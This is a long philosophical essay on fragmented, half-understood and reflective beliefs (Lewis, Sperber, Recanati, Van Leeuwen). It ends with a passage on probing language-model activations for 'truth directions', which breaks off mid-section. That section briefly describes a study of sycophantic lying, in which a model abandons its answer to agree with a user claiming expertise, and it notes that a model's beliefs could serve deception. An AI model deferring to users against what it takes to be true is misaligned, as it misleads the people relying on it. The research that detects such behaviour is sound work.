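In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, so no single map could show them all. Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which came into action in different situations. In one fragment the street ran east-west and the railroad ran parallel to it, while in the other the railroad ran north-south and the street ran parallel to that.

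If someone on Nassau Street had asked Lewis the way east, he would have pointed along the street. If he had wanted to watch the sunset from the train, he would have looked out of a side window, because he thought the train was going north or south. Each action makes sense on some consistent map, but not on the same one. Lewis never believed all three things together, since no fragment contained all of them. When he put them together, he gave up two of the three beliefs and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

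Dividing beliefs into compartments also resolves an objection Schwitzgebel raises to the idea of tacit belief. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so he suggests that anyone with conflicting representations might tacitly believe everything. But if Lewis drew conclusions only within a compartment, he could not have derived from his mistake that the moon is made of cheese.

Robert Stalnaker used compartments to explain why people fail to draw conclusions from their beliefs. The woman with the umbrella may believe that it will rain and that her washing is on the line without realising that her washing will get wet, because she holds the two beliefs in different compartments. She makes the inference when she brings them together. Compartments do not explain how anyone can be ignorant of arithmetic, because a truth of arithmetic holds in all possible worlds and therefore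 in every compartment. Stalnaker had to say that such people are ignorant of what the words or symbols express, which is not very plausible for someone who understands "112" and "divisible by 3".

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have a more flexible account, on which one must say what information is available to a person *for a given task*. Most people can't come up with an English word that ends in "mt", but if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, they say yes at once. Their beliefs aren't contradictory, and it would be misleading to say either that they had the information or that they lacked it, because they had it for checking the word but not for finding it. Similarly, the baseball fielder can use what he sees of the ball's flight to guide his running but not to describe where the ball will land.

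Elga and Rayo represent a person's state with a table that lists the information available to the person for each task. One of Schwitzgebel's examples, which Moore and Botterill retell, would fit such a table. Ben reads in an e-mail that the bridge on his way to work will be closed. He complains to his wife and works out how much longer the journey will take. Early the next morning, still groggy, he drives straight towards the bridge.

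| Ben's task | What the available information implies about the bridge |
|---|---|
| Telling his wife about the journey | It is closed |
| Working out how long the journey will take | It is closed |
| Driving to work half asleep | It is open |

To predict what Ben will do, we find the row for his current task and expect him to do whatever would best get him what he wants if the information in that row were true.

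The trouble is that we can always add another row to the table. Suppose a man who wants to get home turns left at a fork on Monday and right at the same fork on Tuesday. If we give him one row for Mondays and another for Tuesdays, both turns come out as sensible. A table with a separate row for every action could fit any behaviour, including behaviour produced by tossing a coin, so it would predict nothing. A useful table must have far fewer rows than the actions it covers, and we must be able to tell which row applies before we see what the person does. The row for driving half asleep meets this condition, since it implies that a strong coffee would send Ben the long way round. A row for Tuesdays supports no such prediction unless we can say what is special about Tuesdays.

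Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that accounts like Elga and Rayo's only restate the behaviour they are supposed to explain. They propose instead that people literally keep representations in separate stores, so contradictory beliefs can persist because they never interact. But a theorist can posit extra stores as easily as extra rows in Elga and Rayo's table. Moore and Botterill ascribe two contradictory beliefs to Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doubts it in a seminar. He may instead be changing his mind, as people do when they hear a moving sermon and then a good argument.

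Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum try to show that the idea of separate stores predicts something new. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a mother insists that her son doesn't smoke marijuana, though she is suspicious when he comes home with red eyes, and she is harsh about a friend whose child does smoke it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the mother believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and that she relieves the discomfort this causes by criticising her friend. But Schwitzgebel invented the mother and her harshness, so the example is not evidence. A mother with a single uneasy suspicion might be just as harsh.

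An experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite only in passing is better evidence. In 2000 the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner asked experienced bushfire commanders to predict how simulated fires would spread. The commanders made different predictions about physically identical fires, depending on whether they thought firefighters were trying to put the fire out or had lit it to burn off fuel. A fire's purpose does not affect where the wind and slope will carry it, so the commanders seem to have used different knowledge in the two situations. The experimenters also chose the situations in advance, so nobody could add a compartment afterwards to fit the answers. But the commanders need not have had two separate stores, because a network like Network A, with an extra input unit for the fire's purpose, could learn to make both predictions with one set of shared weights.

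## Half-understood beliefs and two ways of believing

In August 1969, in the Dorze country of southern Ethiopia, an old man called Filate asked the French anthropologist Dan Sperber to kill a dragon. Filate said it lived at most two days' walk away, was golden all over, and had a heart of gold and a horn on the nape of its neck. Sperber (1985), in *On Anthropological Knowledge*, recalls that he respected Filate, who was not senile and was too poor to drink. How could such a man believe that a dragon lived nearby?

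Someone who thinks of belief as a map could add a dragon to Filate's map of the hills, but would then have to decide whether its golden heart beats. Sperber imagines Filate answering that he had no idea and was only repeating what he had heard from people who knew better. Filate was not speaking metaphorically either, since he wanted Sperber to kill the dragon. By contrast, the anthropologist Christopher Crocker found that when Bororo men in Brazil say they are red macaws, they are commenting ironically on how much they depend on women, who keep macaws as pets.

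Many anthropologists would have said that people of different cultures live in different worlds, and that Filate's belief was rational in his. Sperber replies that if that were so, ethnographers could hardly understand people after a few months in a village, as most of them think they do. Children would also need far more inborn abilities, just as an animal that could grow up as either a cat or a dog would need the abilities of both, plus some way of telling which to become.

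Sperber thinks the mistake comes earlier, when ethnographers report what people believe. They infer beliefs from what they hear and see, so they can be wrong about a belief's content and about whether "belief" is the right word for the attitude. Sperber himself could easily have been misread this way. He told Filate that he had no gun, and that he would not know how to track the dragon even if he got one. An onlooker would have concluded that Sperber believed in the dragon too. Ethnographers also tend to combine what people say in rituals, in court, in conversation and in answer to questions, as if they meant it all in the same way.

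The anthropologist Rodney Needham had gone further in 1972, arguing that the word "belief" does not pick out any distinct state of mind and that belief "does not constitute a natural resemblance among men". Sperber keeps the word but compares it to "jade", which people use for two minerals that look alike but differ chemically.

### Ideas that fit more than one proposition

Bob hears on the news that stagflation has recently become the main problem of Western economies. He would say that he believes it, although he is not sure what "stagflation" means. Sperber argues that Bob cannot believe the proposition the journalist expressed, because he cannot form that thought. But Bob believes more than just that a string of words is true, since he can put the rest of the sentence in his own words and infer that Western economies have a new problem.

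Sperber thinks ideas can be incomplete, like an address without a street number, which directs a visitor to the right street but not to one particular house. A propositional representation identifies exactly one proposition and corresponds to an idea the person fully understands. A semi-propositional representation can be completed as several different propositions, because the person has not settled what some part of it means. The "proper" interpretation is the one that matches what the speaker meant. Sometimes there is no proper interpretation, because the speaker did not understand the sentence either.

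Suppose Bob believes a journalist who says that stagflation has become the main problem, but he does not know whether "stagflation" means stagnant inflation or inflation combined with a stagnant economy. One might say that he has a definite belief that one or the other has become the main problem. Sperber imagines that Bob later learns that stagnant inflation has indeed become the main problem, but that the journalist meant the combination. The either-or belief would then have been true, yet Bob would feel that he had been wrong, because he had believed what the journalist said and it was false.

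Often nobody could even list the possible meanings of a half-understood statement. Anthropologists who say that people of different cultures live in different worlds are convinced this is true, and they see working out exactly what it means as a task for their research. If they cannot list the possible meanings, they cannot believe a statement that consists of such a list.

A half-understood idea differs from a vague one. In the discussion of his blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (2010), Sperber points out that "this is blue" lacks a clear truth value only for shades near the border with other colours, and we can say which shades those are. The Christian doctrine of the Trinity holds that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Sperber thinks nobody can say, without repeating the doctrine, what the world would have to be like for it to be true.

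Accepting a half-understood idea is often sensible. A child who has just heard of negative numbers can store as much as she understands and learn the rest by doing exercises. A scientist whose theory conflicts with a result may keep the theory while she looks for a better definition of one of its terms. In *Stupefying*, Deigan (2022) observes that people often accept assertions without understanding them, and argues that speakers can exploit this to manipulate a conversation or use it cooperatively.

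### Stored as fact, or vouched for

Bob also holds his belief differently from someone who sees rain through the window. Sperber begins with a mouse that runs away when it detects a cat. The mouse must have a store of representations that it treats as facts, so that adding "a cat is coming" is enough to make it flee. Sperber argues that people also have such a store, which other philosophers call the belief box. An intuitive belief is a representation kept in this store, where the mind freely uses it as a premise.

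Labeling the representation "I believe this" would not make it a belief. Mary might have the thought "I believe that the Earth is flat" while daydreaming. For the label to turn the thought into a belief, she would have to believe the label too, which would require another label, and so on without end.

People can also think about representations. Mary's store may contain the fact that Peter believes the Earth is flat. The idea of a flat Earth is then in her mind, but only as part of a thought about Peter, so she does not act on it. She can still reason with it by briefly considering "the Earth is flat" on its own, working out that a flat thing is not spherical, and concluding that Peter believes the Earth is not spherical.

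Sometimes the surrounding thought vouches for the one inside it. You ask a railway employee about the last Sunday train to Oxford, and he tells you that it leaves at 11:45. You may then store the following thought:

*A railway employee, whose word on trains can be relied on, told me that the last train to Oxford on a Sunday leaves at 11:45.*

Sperber writes such a thought as V(R), where R is the representation that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45 and V is the context that gives you reason to accept it. V(R) is an intuitive belief, because you have stored it as a fact. You believe R on the basis of V(R), which makes R a reflective belief. If your companion asks about the train, you will say that it is at 11:45, relying on the employee's authority. V can also be a proof, or the thought that only heathens would deny R.

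You may also copy R into the store as a separate fact, and then you believe the same thing twice. Months later you might remember the time of the train but not the employee. Sperber's example of a change in the other direction is Cosmas, a sixth-century monk who had travelled widely and presumably took it for granted on his journeys that the Earth was flat. He later defended this view in a book, with arguments from Scripture and from the absurdity of people living on the opposite side. V can also change while R stays the same. Mathematicians were convinced of Fermat's last theorem long before anyone proved it in 1994, but they could use it as a premise in proving other theorems only once it was proved.

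Sperber has combined the distinctions about content and attitude since 1982. In his early work he called intuitive beliefs "factual" and reflective beliefs "representational". *On Anthropological Knowledge* gives a standard of rationality for each combination:

| | Intuitive (factual) belief | Reflective (representational) belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Fully understood (propositional)** | Demanding standard | Lenient standard |
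| **Half understood (semi-propositional)** | Never rational | Very lenient standard |

An intuitive belief is rational only if the believer has checked that it is consistent with her closely related beliefs. She cannot do this with a half-understood idea, because she cannot work out all that follows from it. Sperber therefore thinks it would always be irrational to store one as a fact, and he guesses that human minds filter such ideas out.

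A person can reasonably hold a reflective belief as long as she has good reason to trust whatever supports it. If she understands the content, as scientists usually understand their hypotheses, she can also check it against her other beliefs. If she only half understands it, she has little to go on except the source. For example, if her truthful parents tell her that the village diviner always speaks the truth but in riddles, she can reasonably accept his riddles. Accepting them commits her to very little, because the more things a riddle might mean, the less she claims by saying that it is true when properly interpreted.

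Sperber thinks most of the beliefs that puzzle ethnographers are reflective and half understood. Catholics call certain doctrines mysteries and say their meaning is beyond human understanding. In other religions, people who share a belief argue about what it means, or say their ancestors knew. The Nuer of Sudan told the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard that twins are birds, not merely like birds, but they did not mean that twins have beaks and feathers.

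These examples fit the theory, but Sperber also relies on a weaker argument, that if a belief would be irrational as an intuitive belief, this alone is reason enough to classify it as reflective and half understood. Davidson's interpreter makes a similar assumption when she takes a speaker to be mostly right. Such an assumption may be useful for interpreting people, but anyone who makes it cannot then cite the resulting interpretations as evidence that people are rational.

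### When a belief cannot be unpacked

Sperber agrees that people often turn a reflective belief into an ordinary one. If you trust the railway employee and know what he said, you will probably conclude that the last train is at 11:45 and store that. Sperber calls the claim that people always do this when they have a belief that vouches for the content "disquotational incontinence". If the claim were true, a reflective belief would be only a step on the way to an ordinary one. In his earlier work he argued that it would be reckless to store half-understood ideas as ordinary beliefs and reason from them, because contradictions could go unnoticed. By 1997 he thought this argument reasonable but not compelling, since the mind might be badly designed.

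He therefore offered a new argument, based on the concepts a person has. To store a content as a fact, she needs concepts to represent it, and she has a limited number at any given time. But she can think *about* a word for which she has no concept, by putting it in something like mental quotation marks. She can therefore store the thought that a content is true even if she could not represent that content on its own. She cannot separate the content from this thought and store it as a fact, because she lacks a concept needed to represent it.

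Sperber's example is a girl called Lisa, who has always understood "Sun" as the name of one object. Her science teacher, whom she trusts, says there are millions of suns in the universe. She can store the fact that he said there are millions of "suns", and she can guess that there are millions of things like the Sun. But she realises that he means something more specific, for which she has no concept. We would still say that Lisa believes there are millions of suns. She will say so herself, and she will infer that there are many.

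A boy who hears about the Trinity at Sunday school is in a slightly different position. He knows every word in "the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one", but he cannot combine them into a complete thought. He can only store that the sentence must be true, whatever it means.

Sperber adds that people can fully understand an idea yet be able to use it only through deliberate thought. Most people who know what a prime factor is would need time to work out that the prime factors of 9139 are 13, 19 and 37, though a few mathematicians might see it at once. An idea can also move from deliberate to effortless use. Children have to think about whether a number is odd or even, but adults know immediately.

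The argument from missing concepts applies only to half-understood ideas. When people understand a claim, they seem to unpack it readily. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. If they had believed the paint was there only because it was reported, they should have stopped using that belief once the report was withdrawn. The sleeper effect, in which people come to believe a claim they first read in a newspaper they distrust, also suggests that people easily separate claims from their sources.

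In *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, the developmental psychologist György Gergely asked whether people with reflective beliefs have to remember where they got them. Such a requirement would be awkward for Sperber, because young children are notoriously bad at remembering their sources. Sperber answered that people need only go on believing that the source, whoever it was, could be trusted, or that everybody knows the thing in question. He also said that we cannot tell by introspection which kind of belief we have. These answers are consistent with his theory, but they make it harder to test. If we cannot identify the kind of belief from memory or introspection, we have to look at how people reason. Sperber predicts that someone who tries to use a half-understood idea as a premise will often get stuck.

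### Borrowed meanings

François Recanati holds that half-understood beliefs have determinate contents and that holding one involves no special attitude. *Deferential Concepts* (Recanati 2000) discusses a woman who has no idea what arthritis is. Her doctor tells her that she has it, and she tells her husband, "I have arthritis." Keith Donnellan suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment the doctor calls "arthritis". Recanati thinks she believes exactly what the doctor believes, though she thinks of it differently. When the doctor says "you" and she says "I", both words refer to her, but by different rules. Similarly, the doctor thinks of arthritis as a certain disease of the joints, and the woman thinks of it as whatever the doctor means by "arthritis". Recanati calls hers a deferential concept. It has the same content as the doctor's because she borrows the content from him.

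On Recanati's view, Bob believes what the journalist said about stagflation. Sperber's own story supports this, because in it Bob feels that he was wrong because what the journalist meant was false. If the truth of Bob's belief depends on what the journalist meant, it is natural to say that this is the belief's content. Sperber can correctly reply that Bob doesn't grasp this content, but then the dispute is mostly about whether something Bob doesn't grasp can be part of what he believes.

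Recanati's account also weakens the argument about Lisa. If she has a deferential concept of suns, she can store "there are millions of suns" with her other facts. Her attitude would be plain belief, unusual only in its concept, which makes some inferences easy and others impossible. She can conclude at once that there are more than a thousand suns, but she cannot tell what would count as one. An astronomer can, but there may be questions about stars that the astronomer can't answer either, so the difference between them looks like one of degree.

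Recanati holds, however, that a person can use a word deferentially, borrowing its meaning from others, only if somebody at the end of the chain understands it without deferring to anyone else. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, retells an example by Andrew Woodfield in which the members of a sect believe that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened". If even the sect's guru doesn't understand the phrase, there is no meaning to borrow and, on Recanati's view, no determinate content.

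It also matters from whom a person borrows a word's meaning. Suppose a boy learns from his teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, but the teacher wrongly uses the word for a wider class of figures of speech. A linguist tells the boy that there are very few synecdoches in Cicero, and he accepts the correction. If he had borrowed the teacher's meaning, he and the linguist would have been talking about different things, and he would not have changed his mind. Thuns suggests that the boy relies on his teacher for reasons to say something about Cicero, but on experts in rhetoric for the meaning of the word. However, Thuns rejects Recanati's requirement that every chain of borrowing must end with someone who understands, because the only way to save it would be to let people defer to an idealised community of future speakers.

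Recanati seems to be right about stagflation and suns, since economists and astronomers know what the words mean. Sperber has the better account of the alpha-enlightened, and perhaps of the Trinity. A Christian could answer that God understands the Trinity and that believers borrow the meaning from him. But then nobody could tell whether believers have a belief with a definite content without first settling whether God exists. Filate may have been in the same position as the sect. He could have heard about the dragon from a trader who was himself repeating something he did not understand. (Chains of borrowed meaning also matter for language models, which learn words from what other people have written.)

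### Compost and rum

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch thinks Sperber exaggerates the difference between religious and everyday beliefs. Bloch says witches are as obvious to the Zande of central Africa as cows are. Sperber replies that the Zande always have reasons in mind for their beliefs about witches, such as the authority of their diviners, but need no comparable reasons for their beliefs about cows.

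Bloch answered with an example from his garden. He puts compost on his cabbages without thinking about why. If they fail to grow, he thinks about it and finds he cannot explain how compost helps. He asks a biochemist friend, does not follow the explanation, but does what the friend recommends. Bloch compares this with pouring a little rum on the ground for the ancestors before taking a drink. Someone who always does this may fall ill, wonder whether he once forgot, and ask a wise man, whose answer he only half understands. In Bloch's view, an intuitive belief becomes reflective as soon as we question it, and a belief we thought we understood becomes half understood. He concludes that we always live in a semi-propositional world and that there is nothing special about ancestors.

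Sperber agrees that questioning can make an intuitive belief reflective. Bloch had done this when he asked Zafimaniry villagers whether animals think. The villagers looked for arguments, found some good ones, and enjoyed the discussion. When he asked whether the dead think, they could not reconcile their rituals with common sense, and they left the matter to people with more authority. Sperber takes this to show that they were unsure what their belief meant but had no doubt that they should hold it. It is equally possible that they understood the question well enough and were unsure of the answer.

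Sperber disagrees that a few questions turn an ordinary belief into a half-understood one. Most people have never heard of the puzzles about knowledge that the philosopher Edmund Gettier made famous. In one, a clock has stopped at 11:15, and someone happens to look at it at 11:15. She has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most philosophers deny that she *knows* the time. People who could not explain why philosophers deny this still use "know" sensibly when they decide whom to trust.

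Some evidence supports Bloch's point. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people rated their understanding of zips, flush toilets and other devices lower after trying to explain step by step how they work. So a little questioning can show people that they understand less than they thought. But someone who cannot explain how a zip works usually knows what it means for one to be stuck. Sperber counts a belief as propositional if the believer understands it well enough for ordinary purposes, and by that standard most beliefs about zips qualify.

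Sperber also suggests a test. Suppose gardeners hear about a people with the same climate who never water their plants and do nothing else to stop them drying out. The gardeners would be astonished or refuse to believe it. People who pour rum for their ancestors would not be surprised to hear about a society where nobody does this, and they would not infer that misfortune must follow there. Sperber concludes that beliefs about watering are intuitive and well understood, and that beliefs about the rum are reflective and half understood. He thinks beliefs about compost fall in between.

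Testing what people infer is a good idea, since they may talk about ancestors and plants in much the same way. But Sperber only predicts the answers, and another explanation would also fit them. The rum pourers might believe that ancestors punish neglect by their own descendants and take no interest in strangers. That belief is clear, and anyone who held it would also expect other societies to come to no harm.

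### Religious credence

In "Religious Credence Is Not Factual Belief" (2014), the American philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen separates religious from everyday belief without appealing to how well people understand them. On his account, factual beliefs guide people in every setting, even during make-believe. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone still knows it is a banana and does not expect it to ring. Factual beliefs also supply the background for whatever else people imagine or suppose, and they tend to give way to contrary evidence. Van Leeuwen argues that "religious credence" is a different attitude, which guides people mainly in religious settings, resists ordinary evidence, and leaves believers free to add details of their own. A woman who talks to her dead grandmother at the grave may fully understand what it would mean for her grandmother to hear. Her belief would not be half-understood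 in Sperber's sense, but it could still be a credence on Van Leeuwen's view.

Some of his evidence also comes from Madagascar, where Rita Astuti and Paul Harris (2008) asked Vezo villagers which of a dead man's abilities still worked. The villagers were more likely to say that he could still think or feel after a story about his tomb and the rituals there than after a story about his death. Deepak Malhotra (2010) found that religious people in online charity auctions were more likely than others to respond to an appeal to keep bidding for charity, but only on days when they had been to a place of worship.

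Neil Levy (2017) objects that factual beliefs also depend on the setting, so the contrast does not show that religious beliefs involve a different attitude. This is a strong objection. Ben was half asleep when he drove towards a bridge he had read was closed, and the fire commanders' predictions depended on whether they thought firefighters had lit the fire. Both cases clearly involve factual beliefs. The Sunday bidders may just have been reminded of something they believed all week.

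Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne (2016) object that some people act on their religion in settings where Van Leeuwen would expect factual beliefs to take over, as when parents rely on prayer and refuse medical treatment for a sick child. Van Leeuwen replies that such people are not typical. That may be true, but then his distinction is between two ways of holding religious beliefs, not between religious beliefs and others. Sperber's distinction is also between ways of holding a belief, since Cosmas believed that the Earth is flat both intuitively and reflectively.

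Ordinary speech provides some independent evidence for two ways of believing. Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann (2021) asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with the local equivalent of "think" or "believe". In all five countries, they chose "believe" more often for religious statements than for matters of fact. Sperber had supposed that most people are unaware of the difference between the attitudes he describes, but these choices suggest that they notice some difference. However, people might instead choose "believe" because religious claims are more controversial, or because they are less certain of them.

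### What a sincere statement shows

Sperber's theory preserves much of the view that beliefs are separate inner causes. In his theory, intuitive beliefs are stored representations, and the mind uses particular ones as premises. But he denies that a person who sincerely says that P must have P stored as an intuitive belief. She may have stored only V(P), a belief that P is backed by a teacher, a priest or a proof. Saying that she believes P can then be correct by ordinary standards, and predict what she says, even though the stored state that makes her say it has a different content.

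In an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996), American students said that God can attend to any number of things at once. But when they recalled short stories about God, many remembered him finishing one task before turning to another, a detail that was not in the stories. They seem to have made sense of the stories using a different idea of God from the one they sincerely asserted.

The difference would also show when someone changes her mind. Suppose you are hurrying to catch the 11:45 to Oxford when you learn that the railway employee was new and had been guessing. If you believe in the train only because he vouched for it, you should lose that belief at once. If you have also stored it as a separate fact, it may survive, as the belief about the paint did in the warehouse experiment. Reflective beliefs can also disappear in large groups. If Lisa stops trusting her science teacher,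 she may give up her belief in millions of suns together with most of what he told her about planets, whereas Henry could forget where his car keys were and nothing else.

Half-understood beliefs also weaken the claim that we can generalise about people by what their beliefs mean. Anyone who believes that snow delays the trains will probably expect a late one when it snows. Knowing that someone believes in the Trinity helps us predict what she will say in church, but helps much less in predicting what she will infer from it. Yet such beliefs can move people to act. Filate said he had come to see Sperber three times before finding him at home. On Sperber's account, the stored belief that brought Filate there may have been about a trader and how far the trader could be trusted, rather than about a dragon.

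## Looking for beliefs in the activations of language models

Researchers can record every activation a language model computes, and can change any of them to see the effect on the answer. Nobody could examine Filate's brain this way to find out whether he had a belief about a dragon or only one about a trader. Many researchers have used this access to language models to search for an inner state that marks statements as true.

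### How a probe works

The main tool is a small classifier called a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) start with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They give each statement to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At a chosen layer, they record the activations for the full stop, because by then the model can draw on the whole sentence. They then subtract the average activations over the training statements, which leaves only the differences between statements.

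The probe receives only the 4,096 activations, not the sentence, and has one weight for each activation. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. If there were only two activations, 0.5 and −1, and the weights were 2 and −1, the total would be 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of 1,116 statements as well as possible. The researchers test the probe on the other 478 statements.

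The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Moving a pattern of activations along this "truth direction" raises the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Researchers often score a probe by how likely it is to rank a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. On statements about cities, the probes of Poulis and colleagues score close to 1 from the fourth layer onward.

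A probe's high score may reflect the text more than the model. If the false statements in a dataset name small countries more often than the true ones do, a probe could score well by detecting small countries, but so could a method that counted words without using the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could predict. If a probe explains 60 per cent of the variation in some quantity, and the floor and ceiling are 50 and 80 per cent, it has recovered only a third of the predictable variation that the simple features miss. Garg computed floors from the text alone for four influential studies, one of them about truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

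Even a probe that does much better than the floor shows only that the information is present. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child does not use that information when she says how old she is. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found something similar in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes to read the person's birth year from activations in the eighth layer. They then replaced the activation along the probe's direction for a person born in, say, the 1920s with that of a person born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved towards the 1980s.

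A probe fitted with no penalty on large weights left only 7 per cent of the variation in birth years unexplained, yet replacing the activation along its direction did not make the predicted decade any more accurate. A probe fitted with a penalty left 25 per cent unexplained, but the same intervention along its direction roughly halved the error. The results differ because fitting sets the weight on each independent component of the activations to its covariance with the birth year, divided by its variance plus the penalty. With no penalty, a component that hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001, gets a weight of 1 from a chance covariance of 0.0001, while a useful component, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, gets a weight of only 0.5. A penalty of 0.1 cuts the first weight to about 0.001 but the second only to about 0.45.

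Emneby and colleagues measured the first probe's fit on the prompts they had used to train it, so some of its apparent accuracy was probably noise. But they also found a probe that decoded well and steered badly in a toy network, where they used every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling a representation in a language model belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

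| Condition | What it requires | A representation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | It marks simple facts about capitals as true only half the time |
| Coherence | It treats logically related statements consistently | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for every subject | A high value means "true" for cities but "false" for numbers |
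| Use | The model relies on it in producing its output | Changing it makes no difference to what the model says |

The accuracy condition is similar to Davidson's principle of charity. If beliefs are to explain why a model does well, most of them should be true. But we can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes statements such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". On settled questions, the true statements are nearly always also the ones that most Westerners accept or that are easy to verify online, so a probe could be tracking one of those properties instead. Requiring coherence does not remove this problem. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, essentially by requiring it to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than being believed by the model also meet this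 requirement.

Uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model might track truth differently for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of truth. They also recognise that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations.

Use is the hardest condition to test. Testing it is easy for grammar, because researchers can change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular and check whether the model then predicts "is" instead of "are". Beliefs are harder because true beliefs help a model deceive as well as inform, so researchers can't say how its answer should change when a belief does unless they know what the model is trying to do. Inferring a person's beliefs from her actions is difficult for the same reason.

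### The early search for a truth direction

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations of language models and reported that it separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Their datasets contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they trained the classifier on other negated sentences. The classifier had therefore not learned to detect truth in general.

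Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked for a direction that worked for different topics and sentence structures. They also tested whether a model used the direction, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They asked the model whether a statement was true or false, shifted the model's activations along the candidate direction, and checked whether the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. The changes gave some evidence that the model used the direction. But in some cases they found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity.

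Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024. They proposed that two directions carry information about truth. One, *G*, distinguishes true from false in every sentence. The other, *P*, distinguishes them in affirmative sentences but points the opposite way in negated ones. The difference between true and false statements is then *G* + *P* for affirmative sentences and *G* − *P* for negated ones. If a probe learns *G* + *P* from affirmative sentences, its scores for true and false negated sentences differ by

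(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|².

So the probe works on negated sentences if *G* is longer than *P*, performs at chance if they are equally long, and labels true sentences false and false ones true if *P* is longer.

Poulis and colleagues found all three situations in one model. At the seventh layer of Llama-3.1-8B, *P* accounts for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and *G* for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounts for about a third. *G* dominates by the middle layers. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative sentences score close to 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but work well in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

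*P* seems to register whether the city and the country belong together. "Paris is not in France" would get a high value because Paris and France belong together, even though the sentence is false. The network takes account of "not" only in later layers. A probe at an early layer may therefore pick up an association that the model needs to evaluate a statement, before the model has evaluated it.

### How far truth directions generalise

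Probes on later layers sometimes generalize well to new subjects. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at layer 25 only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities, including negated ones. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain this result.

The probes did much worse on statements that required several steps, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on statements like this scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. A low score here is weak evidence against a truth direction, because the model may not have finished counting by the full stop, and so may not yet have a belief for the probe to detect. It is harder to reconcile a truth direction with the finding that putting "Is the following correct?" before statements about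 cities made the direction for them almost perpendicular to the old one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but failed on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, with scores of about 0.55. To produce such lies, the researchers asked the model a science question and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again with a note in which the user favoured a different answer and claimed, for instance, to have a doctorate in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie.

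This label may be wrong. Someone who changes her answer after hearing from a mathematician may have changed her mind. If the model had been persuaded, a probe that correctly read what the model took to be true would not flag the new answer, and a score near 0.5 would be the right result. However, a probe trained on the sycophantic answers themselves could identify them almost perfectly, so the model does represent something distinctive about them. That might be the fact that it is deferring to the user, which it could do whether or not it had been persuaded.

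Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, and it worked well on every kind. They conclude that the same network contains truth directions ranging from very general to very specific. This largely reconciles the earlier results. It also means that a probe can fail on a new kind of statement even though another direction would have worked.

### How stable they are

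We expect a person's beliefs to stay the same during a conversation unless she learns something. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether the same is true of a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3. They trained a probe on right and wrong answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They included examples in which a user announced "opposite day", when the model should give wrong answers, so that the probe would not simply learn which answer the model was supposed to give.

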